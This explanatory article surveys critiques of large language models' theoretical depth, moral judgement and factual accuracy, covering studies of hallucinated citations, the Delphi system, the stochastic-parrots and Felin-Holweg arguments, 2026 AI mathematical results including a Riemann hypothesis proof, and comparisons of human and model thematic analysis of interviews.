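# Limits of large language models in theoretical depth, ethical reasoning and factual accuracy

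## What critics say language models cannot do, and how the claims are tested

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. People use them to summarise research, draft arguments, get advice and look up facts. Scholars who check the output repeatedly report shallow theory, crude ethical judgement, and falsehoods stated in the same assured tone as facts, which are called hallucinations. Researchers have tested all three claims, and the results depend a good deal on the model, the task and the person grading.

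### How a model produces an answer

Training starts from a large collection of text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts its parameters, or numerical weights, to reduce the prediction error. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, calls this stage pre-training. In post-training, developers change the weights again so that the model follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. Many products also give the model outside help, such as a document search, while it answers.

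To answer a question, the trained model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure. In simplified notation, the rule in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

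where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are the ones the model learned. Suppose three candidate words then have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. Always taking the likeliest token gives dull, repetitive text and unrestricted random drawing gives poor text, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, so most models use a temperature setting to steer between the two.

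The same question can therefore get different answers. An unlikely token drawn near the start changes the text the model uses to predict the rest. A researcher who asks a question once sees only one of the possible answers, so the guide recommends trying several temperatures and reporting the settings along with the model and the prompt.

### The three complaints

Theoretical depth is the degree to which a text explains its subject through new concepts, mechanisms or arguments, rather than only describing or summarising. Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026), in *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write literature reviews on AI in education. In a review on ethics and algorithmic bias, one passage moves from "brokerage" in academic careers to the value of postdoctoral training to multi-agent learning in the video game StarCraft. Each sentence summarises a paper, but the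 passage does not connect the papers to one another or to bias in schools.

Delphi, a 2021 research system that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of conduct, illustrates the claim that language models miss ethical nuance. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts its answers about spending on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi said that $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. It is hard to name a view about extravagance that would accept $15 million but not $15 billion.

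Hallucination means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In scholarship it often takes the form of a bad citation. *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis*, a 2026 study of clinicians learning to write with AI, counts two kinds: references that do not exist, and real references attached to claims they do not support. Models also invent quotations. Gierbolini-Rivera (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, describes a study in which the small model Mistral-7B fabricated quotes when used to find themes in qualitative data. Hallucination rates have fallen for some products, but *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* attributes the problem to word prediction itself and expects it to persist.

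These complaints often appear together. Gierbolini-Rivera reviewed 42 studies of AI in qualitative health research, which works from interviews and other texts. Three of the four studies on developing themes reported forced or misapplied theory. Four of the five on extracting quotes reported quotes that the model had invented, paraphrased or attributed to the wrong person. All four on interpretation found the models weaker than human researchers on theory, context or nuance. *From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026), which covers 151 papers across the sciences and humanities, lists all three complaints in one paragraph: confident error, no capacity for ethical self-examination, and little original insight.

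These reviews support some of the complaints better than others. Afroogh and colleagues cite one source for each of their three claims and deliberately exclude mathematics and computer science. The reviews also use "ethics" in different senses. Gierbolini-Rivera mostly uses the word for bias, privacy and human oversight, and *LLMs4All* (2025), a review across academic disciplines, lists "ethical misuse" beside a lack of logical depth. Those are problems with how people use models, and a model's ability to reason well about moral questions has to be tested separately.

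### Turning complaints into measurements

Researchers measure depth by asking experts to grade a text or by comparing it with human work on the same material. Chaudhry and colleagues used expert grading. They had Gemini write two reviews on each of ten questions, one with a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and one with a short window in several passes. Two specialists in AI for education scored ten reviews each against a rubric of 15 criteria, each worth one to five points. Their agreement was substantial on the small share of reviews that both scored.

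All 20 reviews scored between 52 and 61 out of 75, which put 18 in the "good" band and two in "excellent". The authors still called many of them descriptive and found their failure to connect sources disappointing. Reviews with these weaknesses can score well because the rubric also gives points for structure, recent references and correct citation format, which a review can earn without explaining anything. The long-window reviews averaged slightly higher, 56.9 against 55.4, although the authors found them more repetitive and descriptive. The points for analysis and synthesis are therefore a better measure of depth than the total.

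One problem in testing these claims is construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025), which examines models in social science research, warns that a model may match human coders on a narrow measure, such as agreement on surface-level labels, and still lack an expert's understanding of the subject.

Researchers test a model's ethical ability by scoring its verdicts, its consistency or the quality of its reasons. To score verdicts, they compare the model's answers with human ones. To score consistency, they change one detail of a case and check whether the verdict changes, which it may if the detail is relevant but should not if it is irrelevant. To score reasons, a grader judges whether the model's explanation identifies what matters in the case. High verdict scores show moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers by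 any means, but do not establish moral competence, which is giving acceptable answers based on the morally relevant considerations.

Hallucination is the easiest of the three to count. Graders split an answer into separate claims and check each against a source. They also need to count abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know, separately from right and wrong answers. For example, one model might answer all 100 questions on a test and get 60 right, while another answers only 60, gets 50 right and abstains on the rest. The first model has higher accuracy over all 100 questions, but it also gives 40 false answers, compared with 10 from the second.

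Expert time is expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of a model or a person. An LLM judge may overlook the same things as the models it grades, so careful studies check its grades against human ones. A score also means little without a human baseline, the score people get on the same task under the same conditions. Chaudhry and colleagues did not score any human-written reviews with their rubric, so nobody knows whether a good doctoral student would have scored 57 or 70.

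The last concept is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and task format used to bring out what a model can do. Elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, measured how often models predicted the moral judgements of crowdworkers, people paid small sums for online tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 60.2% right when simply asked, but this understated its ability. With worked examples in the prompt it got 82.8%, more than the 79.5% that the much newer GPT-4 got without any.

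### The "stochastic parrots" critique

Much of this debate's vocabulary comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned against building ever larger models. They objected to the energy cost and the prejudices in web text, but the paper is best remembered for its argument about meaning. They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that training data contain only the forms. Readers of fluent text supply the meaning themselves by imagining a speaker with beliefs and intentions, even when there is none. On this account, a model stitches together word sequences according to probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

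All three later complaints can be traced to that paper. Text without meaning behind it can hardly explain anything. Web text over-represents the views of privileged groups, so a model trained on it will reproduce their moral blind spots. And synthetic text enters conversations with no one accountable for its truth.

The evidence was narrower than the argument. Bender and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from language tests, which showed how much the models had relied on them. The models they list range from BERT, which Google released in 2018, to GPT-3 and Switch-C. All of them predate ChatGPT, and developers have long since replaced them. But the argument about form and meaning does not depend on a model's size, so better test scores alone cannot refute it.

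In *Language Models Model Language*, Borchmann (2025), of the AI research group at the software company Snowflake, argues that the critics' premise rests on contestable theories of language, which they treat as settled. Borchmann follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, for whom language is everything that people say and write, organised mainly by frequency of use. On this view, a model needs only to master how the word "justice" relates to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words in order to use it correctly. This argument better supports a model's command of language than its reliability. A system can master how people talk about a subject and still get the subject wrong, and Borchmann acknowledges that users meet confident factual errors.

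### Delphi and the objections to it

Delphi, a language model trained to make moral judgements, was a practical test of the ethical question. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released it to the public in October 2021, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it received more than four million queries. The researchers started from a version of an 11-billion-parameter Google model that had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements by crowdworkers, most of whom were educated white Americans.

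Delphi's answers could look subtle. It returned "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. On unseen examples, its answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi, which had trained on other judgements from the same collection as the test examples.

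Carnegie Council reports that visitors to Delphi's site could easily draw racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements from it, and that a disclaimer appeared within days. Jiang and colleagues later tested the model systematically by combining 213 social identities with 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted each statement Delphi rejected as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall and about 6% for statements that identified people by economic status. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. They take this as a sign that the model had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices.

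Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object to the Delphi project itself. They point out that some of the training material is not about morality. For example, Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice. They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think, because answering "it's wrong" to whatever a user types in amounts to prescribing how to act. Their deepest objection is that ethics develops through argument and dissent from accepted norms, so the average opinion of one population at one moment cannot stand in for it. They add that nobody can hold a program responsible for its verdict.

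Jiang and colleagues answer part of this. They trace their method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases, and later added that principles of justice must correct those judgements. They say Delphi looks for the patterns but doesn't apply the correcting principles. They defend the broad training material by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between morality and social convention, but an allergy is a matter of neither. They concede that Delphi has biases and cultural gaps. For example, it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where it gives offence. The specific failures are those of a system that nobody would now build in the same way, but the complaint about accountability stands and applies to any model that people ask for moral advice.

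### Four questions to ask of any test

A recent paper may have tested older models, so the first thing to check is which models the researchers used. Chaudhry and colleagues posted their paper in August 2026, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they tested, dates from 2024. In Gierbolini-Rivera's review, 30 of the 42 studies appeared in 2025, yet versions of ChatGPT account for nearly two-thirds of all model uses, and most of those were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. These results may not apply to frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date.

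Results also depend on the task. Gierbolini-Rivera cites an analysis of Japanese interviews in which ChatGPT-4 agreed with human coders on more than 80% of descriptive themes but only about 30% of culturally nuanced ones. Reporting either figure alone would be accurate, but the two would suggest opposite conclusions about the model.

Results also depend on whom researchers compare the model with. "Human performance" may mean that of a professor, a student or a paid online worker. In another study from the same review, ChatGPT-4 worked much faster than novice coders and produced about as many codes and themes, but the novices' analyses were richer and more transparent.

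The result of a test can depend on who grades it. Experts are the usual graders, but in Stanford HAI's *LLMs Aren’t Ready for Prime Time. Fixing Them Will Be Hard*, the psychologist David Yeager points out that clinicians often disagree about what to advise and often misjudge what will help a patient. Yeager and colleagues had a model write a speech to calm pupils on their first day of middle-school mathematics. The speech sounded like something a teacher would say, so graders who marked it on how it sounded could easily have passed it, but it did not reduce the pupils' anxiety. After further training on speeches by expert teachers, the model wrote new ones that gave about 80% of the benefit of the experts' own.

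## The argument that predicting text cannot produce new theory, and the mathematics of 2026

Grading samples of writing, as Chaudhry and colleagues did, shows only how certain models did on certain tasks. Some critics make the broader claim that a system trained to predict text can never produce new theory, whatever its size and however people prompt it. Two management scholars, Felin and Holweg (2024), give the fullest version of this argument in *Theory Is All You Need*. They meant it to cover science as well as business, so the mathematical results that AI produced in 2026 directly test it.

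### The argument from past data

Felin and Holweg's reasoning runs in five steps:

1. A language model learns statistical associations between words from text that people have already written.
2. It has no other access to the truth. It treats a claim as true to the extent that its training text repeats it.
3. New theory often starts from a belief that the existing evidence does not support, or even contradicts. Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry.
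4. People who hold such a belief reason about causes, work out which experiments would bear on it, and so produce evidence that did not exist before.
5. A system that fits its output to past data can neither form such a belief nor act on it. It can restate and recombine what people know, but it cannot originate theory except by a random fluke.

To illustrate the second step, they imagine a model trained on everything written up to 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Most of its astronomy would come from Aristotle, Ptolemy and the textbooks that followed them, which placed the Earth at the centre and predicted the planets' movements well. Copernicus had argued in 1543 that the Sun was at the centre, but his book would be one among thousands. If asked about Galileo, the model would generate an answer that described his view as delusional. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho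 Brahe, an eminent astronomer whose writings on the subject were popular.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never fly because no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds. The physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in it. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in an attempt in 1896. In 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. Felin and Holweg say that no rational person should have believed in flight on the evidence available, and Wilbur Wright himself wrote of being "afflicted" with the belief.

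The Wright brothers asked why earlier attempts had failed. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, but the Wrights watched how birds position their wings when they bank and turn. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of many shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high. They obtained these new data only because they had acted on a belief that the old data did not justify.

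The example supports the argument less than it seems to. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a contrarian belief that turned out to be right, and that nobody can reliably tell such a belief from a delusion in advance. They also note that Kelvin's work on the behaviour of gases was highly relevant to flight. Much of what the Wrights needed was therefore already on record, and a system that reasoned well about that record might have made some progress towards flight, though it would still have needed the wind tunnel.

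Their evidence about real models is thin. They cite research in which models from 2024 or earlier did much worse than people after researchers slightly reworded familiar logic puzzles. In a footnote, they allow that future AI might reproduce the kind of reasoning they attribute only to humans. This is hard to reconcile with the five steps, which, if sound, would apply to any system that learns from past text.

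### Complaints about explanation and upbringing

Linguists have also asked whether a trained model could count as a theory of language, since it produces grammatical sentences it has never seen. In *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, Chesi (2025) sums up replies from more than a dozen colleagues, nearly all of whom say that simulating language does not explain it. A model can produce good sentences without showing why they are good, and its inner workings are largely unintelligible.

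Chesi partly disagrees. He thinks linguists overuse the phrase "genuine explanation" without saying how to measure it, and he proposes to measure it by length. Of two theories that cover the same facts, the better one is the one people can write more briefly. For example, one small grammar allows the sequences YW and YWB, and another allows YW and BWY. Each has two rules, but the first grammar shortens to one, YW(B), which records that B is optional, as "in the library" is in "read a book in the library". The second does not shorten in this way and does not capture the pattern. A person can usually follow a short theory, so the measure keeps part of what his colleagues want.

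The sociologist Harry Collins and three co-authors argue that language models lack judgement because they have not had a human upbringing. Their 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Society* lists 13 weaknesses of the models, as Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) reports. People learn at home, in class and in working communities how to judge a source, when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. Models get the text without that schooling, and Collins and his co-authors say they have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer even without a reliable basis. This account leaves open whether models could acquire judgement in some other way.

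### The replies from strategy scholars

Felin defended his position at a 2025 conference whose papers appeared in March 2026 as *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). His new evidence for the Galileo example came from "history" models, which researchers at the University of Zurich trained only on books and newspapers from before a cutoff date, in some cases 1913. Felin says that such a model repeats the dominant beliefs of its time and produces nothing useful about the future. He calls this an empirical test but gives no questions, answers or scores. He also cites a study in which venture capitalists who started using machine-learning tools became less likely to fund unusual companies that later had major success. Those tools used predictive analytics to score companies against past cases, and a language model asked to reason about a company might do better or worse.

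Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan, answers that humans also learn only from past experience, so if that ruled out new theory, people couldn't produce it either. A machine also need not copy human thinking, any more than an aeroplane needs to flap its wings. It could search through far more possibilities than a person can, or several copies of a model could debate one another. But it does need a clear signal of success. Winning provides that signal in chess, but business strategy has no equivalent, and Csaszar thinks this is the main obstacle.

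Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School disputes the example of flight, arguing that the Wrights built on 30 years of other people's research and failures. He says most innovation likewise recombines existing knowledge, which a machine can do faster. He accepts that language models lack true causal reasoning but thinks critics compare them with an ideal reasoner instead of a real expert. In a study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities.

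Felin's best point in the exchange is his answer on recombination. The number of possible combinations is astronomical and nearly all are useless, so somebody has to see which are worth trying. He thinks people use a theory to do this, while a model has only a record of which things have gone together before. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, adds that common post-training methods keep a model fairly close to what it learned from text, because moving it further away tends to make it unstable. She asks whether such models will ever be capable of radical novelty.

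Mari Sako of Oxford objects on different grounds. Exam candidates are given a problem, but a strategist first has to decide what the problem is. A machine might become excellent at solving problems and still depend on people to frame them.

### A conjecture about points on a plane

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of these claims because the text a model trains on doesn't contain their solutions, so the model can't solve them by memory and paraphrase alone.

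In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points on a flat surface.

A square grid is a natural first try. A 100-by-100 grid of 10,000 points, with neighbours one unit apart, has 19,800 pairs at distance 1. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size gives more, because points that were 5 units apart are then one unit apart, and the original grid has 56,248 pairs at distance 5. Most points have 12 others at that distance. Four are in the same row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$.

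Larger grids have distances that occur in still more directions. By choosing them well, Erdős showed that the count can reach about

$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

where $c$ is a fixed positive number. The exponent is always above 1, but it sinks towards 1 as the number of points grows. Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the limit and that for any arrangement the exponent would sink to 1 in the end. To refute him, someone had to show that there are ever larger arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The OpenAI model did.

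The arrangements were new, since any earlier example would have settled the question. They also went against the written record, in which Erdős, one of the century's leading mathematicians, had proposed the conjecture and no counterexample had appeared in 80 years. In Felin and Holweg's thought experiment, the model of 1633 gives the answer that most of its sources support. A model that worked that way would have answered that Erdős's conjecture was probably true.

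### Hundreds of results, and a count of the famous ones

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the average result took about three hours of computing. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that puts the number of results at 377 and says most came from a single prompt. Either count is far too high to be explained by the random flukes that Felin and Holweg allow, and a person is unlikely to have supplied the ideas in a single prompt.

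The same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each item needs a colour from a long list, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one item and following the rules from there. The conjecture is about puzzles where either 99% of the rules can hold at once or no more than 1% can. It says that, with enough colours, even telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient method.

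Computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that, as a consequence, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is now known to be NP-hard for many optimisation problems. A proof of this kind needs a construction that turns every case of some known hard problem into a colouring puzzle. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the construction in the AI proof is completely new.

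A count is useful because a few striking cases could mislead. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which the pseudonymous author djbinder published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

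Among the top 300 problems in the count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This is evidence against the common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. A reader might think a counterexample needs less understanding than a general proof, because it can come from searching many cases.

A smaller test in physics had similar results. Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be correct, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Those solutions were unpublished, so the corrections are hard to explain if, as Felin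 and Holweg wrote, a model repeats the words associated with reasoning and does no reasoning of its own. But the physicists chose and precisely defined the calculations, and the test scored final answers, so it does not measure whether the model could propose a new physical theory.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a proof nobody understands

The most famous result came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann made the conjecture in 1859. It concerns the function

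$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n \ge 1} n^{-s}$$

extended to complex numbers $s$, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann thought it very likely that all the zeros with a real part between 0 and 1 have a real part of exactly 1/2. This is equivalent to a statement about prime numbers. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of it, then for some fixed number $C$ and all $x$ from 2 upwards

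$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

Alpöge's part was substantial. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says he began with an easier version of the setting, then steered the work towards one in which two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Torres's digest describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the October results about what a model does alone, though the suggestion he credits to Claude still contributed to a new argument.

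He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), released a day later by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies the proof. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and, using two independent tools, that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several separate programs then checked the logic, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof. The hypothesis is true, and people are more certain of it than of most published theorems.

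They do not yet know why it is true. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Aaronson, in Torres's digest, expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Moshkovitz, who praised the new construction in the Unique Games proof, said OpenAI's October results read like the work of someone on psychedelics. Weinberg quotes her as saying they were "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", though she added that there was a lot to learn from "the aliens".

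This is the linguists' complaint about simulation and explanation again, and it is a reasonable one here. By Chesi's measure, a theory explains well if people can state it briefly, and 17 million lines is too long to meet that standard. But unreadable proofs can contain ideas that people later state well, and Moshkovitz had already found one in the Unique Games proof. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians described the October release as the beginning of human understanding of the results. A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

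### Which part of theorising the results reach

The conclusion that models cannot generate new knowledge is false, so at least one of Felin and Holweg's steps must be wrong. The one most likely to be wrong is the claim that a model's only access to truth is how often its sources repeat something. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers. James Evans, a University of Chicago sociologist who took part in the strategy debate, reports that the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ began to produce something like an internal debate when trained this way, with more conflict on harder problems. Mathematics provides the clear signal that Csaszar asked for, since a proof is either valid or not. A checker can also tell whether the evidence in a proof is sufficient, which is some of what Collins and his co-authors think only schooling does.

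The results do not automatically carry over to fields without such a check. No program can verify an explanation of why a company failed or an interpretation of a set of interviews, so evidence of models' theoretical depth in those fields has to come from the fields themselves.

Even within mathematics, theorising covers several kinds of work, one of which is proving a claim that somebody has already stated. The Riemann proof and the count of 32 famous problems leave little doubt that AI can do this, sometimes with expert guidance and sometimes with almost none.

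Another is inventing a construction, an object or method that nobody had described before. The point arrangements and the Unique Games proof are examples, and both answer Felin's objection about recombination, since a useful construction is one of the rare combinations worth trying. The results are uneven, however. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, and its rank measures how rich the solutions in fractions are. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, so the progress came from applying a known method harder. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have any limit.

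Choosing which concepts and questions matter is a separate ability, and the results provide very little evidence about it. Riemann posed his problem in 1859, Erdős posed his in 1946, and the list of 100 problems includes only questions that mathematicians already discussed a great deal. Felin and Holweg rank formulating a problem above solving one, and Sako's objection relies on the same distinction. Mathematicians often value a problem less for its answer than for the tools and connections they hope to find while solving it, so a machine may solve the problem without providing them. Evans warns, based on his own research, that when scientists adopt AI tools, they gain citations but the range of questions they study shrinks.

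The closest thing to an exception dates from August 2026. An Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased model to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it proved a related result that, according to Anthropic, nobody had set out to find, and it offered to write up the work. The resulting paper names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument. According to the paper, a person posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two human mathematicians set the result in context.

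## Interpreting interviews: description in place of explanation

Interpreting interviews tests a model's theoretical depth in a field where conclusions cannot be formally verified. Researchers in health, education and sociology record people talking about their lives and try to explain what they hear. To test whether a model can do this, they usually compare its analysis with a human analyst's reading of the same transcripts.

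Most of these comparisons use thematic analysis, a method that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out in 2006. The analyst reads the transcripts several times and then codes them, which means attaching a short label to each relevant passage. Suppose a nurse says this:

> I always tell my manager I'm fine.
> The last person who said she wasn't got moved off the ward.

A descriptive code would be "tells manager she is fine", while an interpretive code would be "hides strain to keep her place". The interpretive code links the two sentences with a possible reason for what the nurse does, so it could be wrong.

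The analyst next groups related codes. A nurse who cries in her car during breaks and another who never takes sick leave might join the first under "concealment". From the group the analyst forms a theme, which is a claim about a pattern across the interviews, such as "looking well is part of the job", and checks it against the transcripts. Finally, the analyst relates the theme to theory. This one fits the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's account of emotional labour, in which managing one's feelings is part of the work an employer pays for. The descriptive code would more likely have led to a theme like "communication with managers", which names a topic without explaining anything.

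### Robots, disabled students and one model

*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (Markelius, Dogan et al., 2026) compares a human's and a language model's analyses of interviews from human-robot interaction research. The interviewees were 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a smart speaker as sources of support. One researcher with expertise in disability and education analysed the interviews. The team then explained the study to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and took it through Braun and Clarke's phases of thematic analysis one at a time.

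They first checked whether the human and the model put the same remarks together, whatever they called the groups. For the human's grouping $U$ and the model's grouping $V$, they computed the adjusted mutual information

$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V)=\frac{\mathrm{MI}(U,V)-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}(U,V)]}{\max\{H(U),H(V)\}-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}(U,V)]}$$

Here $\mathrm{MI}$ is how much the human's label for a remark reveals about the model's label, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MI}]$ is the value expected from random labelling, and $H$ measures how varied a set of labels is. A score of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means identical groupings. The scores were 0.231 for themes and 0.225 for subthemes, clearly above chance but far from identical.

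Markelius and colleagues also measured how close the labels were in meaning, using a program that scores similar labels near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. On average, codes scored highest, while subthemes and themes scored lower, with subthemes sometimes the lowest. They attribute the drop to themes requiring the analyst to synthesise many remarks, whereas coding is close to summarising, which models do well.

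Part of the drop may come from wording. The human theme "effort requirements" largely covered the same remarks as the model's "experiencing psychological safety and reduced social burden", yet it was among the themes whose labels scored least similar. The human theme "power dynamics" is better evidence of a difference in interpretation, because the model split those remarks fairly evenly across three themes. Two people would not group the remarks identically either, and there was no second human analyst, so nobody knows how far 0.231 is below the score another person would have received.

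To see how the human and model codes differed, one author examined six remarks, the three with the most similar codes and the three with the least similar. One student feared that robots might carry "sexism, racism, and ableism". The human code was "concern over ableism and other biases", while the model's was "concern about AI bias and discrimination", which omitted "ableism", the most important word in a study of disabled people. The author concluded that the model tended to paraphrase by picking out one prominent detail, whereas a code should interpret the whole remark.

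The six remarks support this only weakly. In one, a student found the robot lifelike, took time to prepare a question, and was then cut off. The model coded this as "robot interrupts before user finishes speaking", and the human coded it as "lifelike", a word the student had used. The human code is no more interpretive than the model's, but the author rated only the model's codes. Markelius and colleagues also note that they tested a single model, whose tendencies may come from its own training.

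### A clinical trial with more to count

*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison, has more data on where detail is lost. It used interviews from a trial of a stress-reduction programme for healthcare workers, who had just been through a virtual-reality simulation. A human expert developed codes from all 99 transcripts, and two people applied them to 20 transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same work twice with the same prompts, and the second time it also had access to Braun and Clarke's account of thematic analysis.

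| | Human researchers | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with the method text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed codes | 65 | 22 | 22 |
| Themes | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Passages selected from 20 interviews | 428 | 417 | 251 |
| Average length of a passage, in words | 50 | 22 | 18 |
| Passages with only one code | 62% | 78% | 91% |

Both versions of the model missed 44% of the passages that the humans selected and three of the nine themes that the humans identified. The humans' themes focused on emotional distress and personal circumstances, while the model's focused on systems and procedures.

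The last two rows are more informative about depth than the number of codes, since an analyst could write 65 codes that only describe. Someone who gives a passage two codes can ask how they are connected, for example whether a nurse's guilt affected which patient she treated first. Short passages with one code each leave less to connect. The human expert also put everything about the simulation's realism under one heading with 11 codes, while the model spread it over four headings with two codes each.

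GPT-4o stopped finding new codes after 15 to 20 transcripts, while the human expert needed all 99 for some topics. Parkington and colleagues count this as efficiency, but it could equally mean that the model had stopped noticing what was new in each interview. It did save labour, taking about 40 hours against 110. The paper's abstract also mentions strong agreement (0.84) in a sentence about the model, but the methods section shows that this was agreement between the two human coders.

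*Evaluating Microsoft Copilot in Qualitative Health Research* reports a similar pattern for another product. In analyzing six interviews, Copilot preserved the essential meaning but mostly kept to what people said outright, missing implied meanings that the human analysis found. It also reworded participants' statements where the method called for exact quotation.

### Which part of the work to hand over

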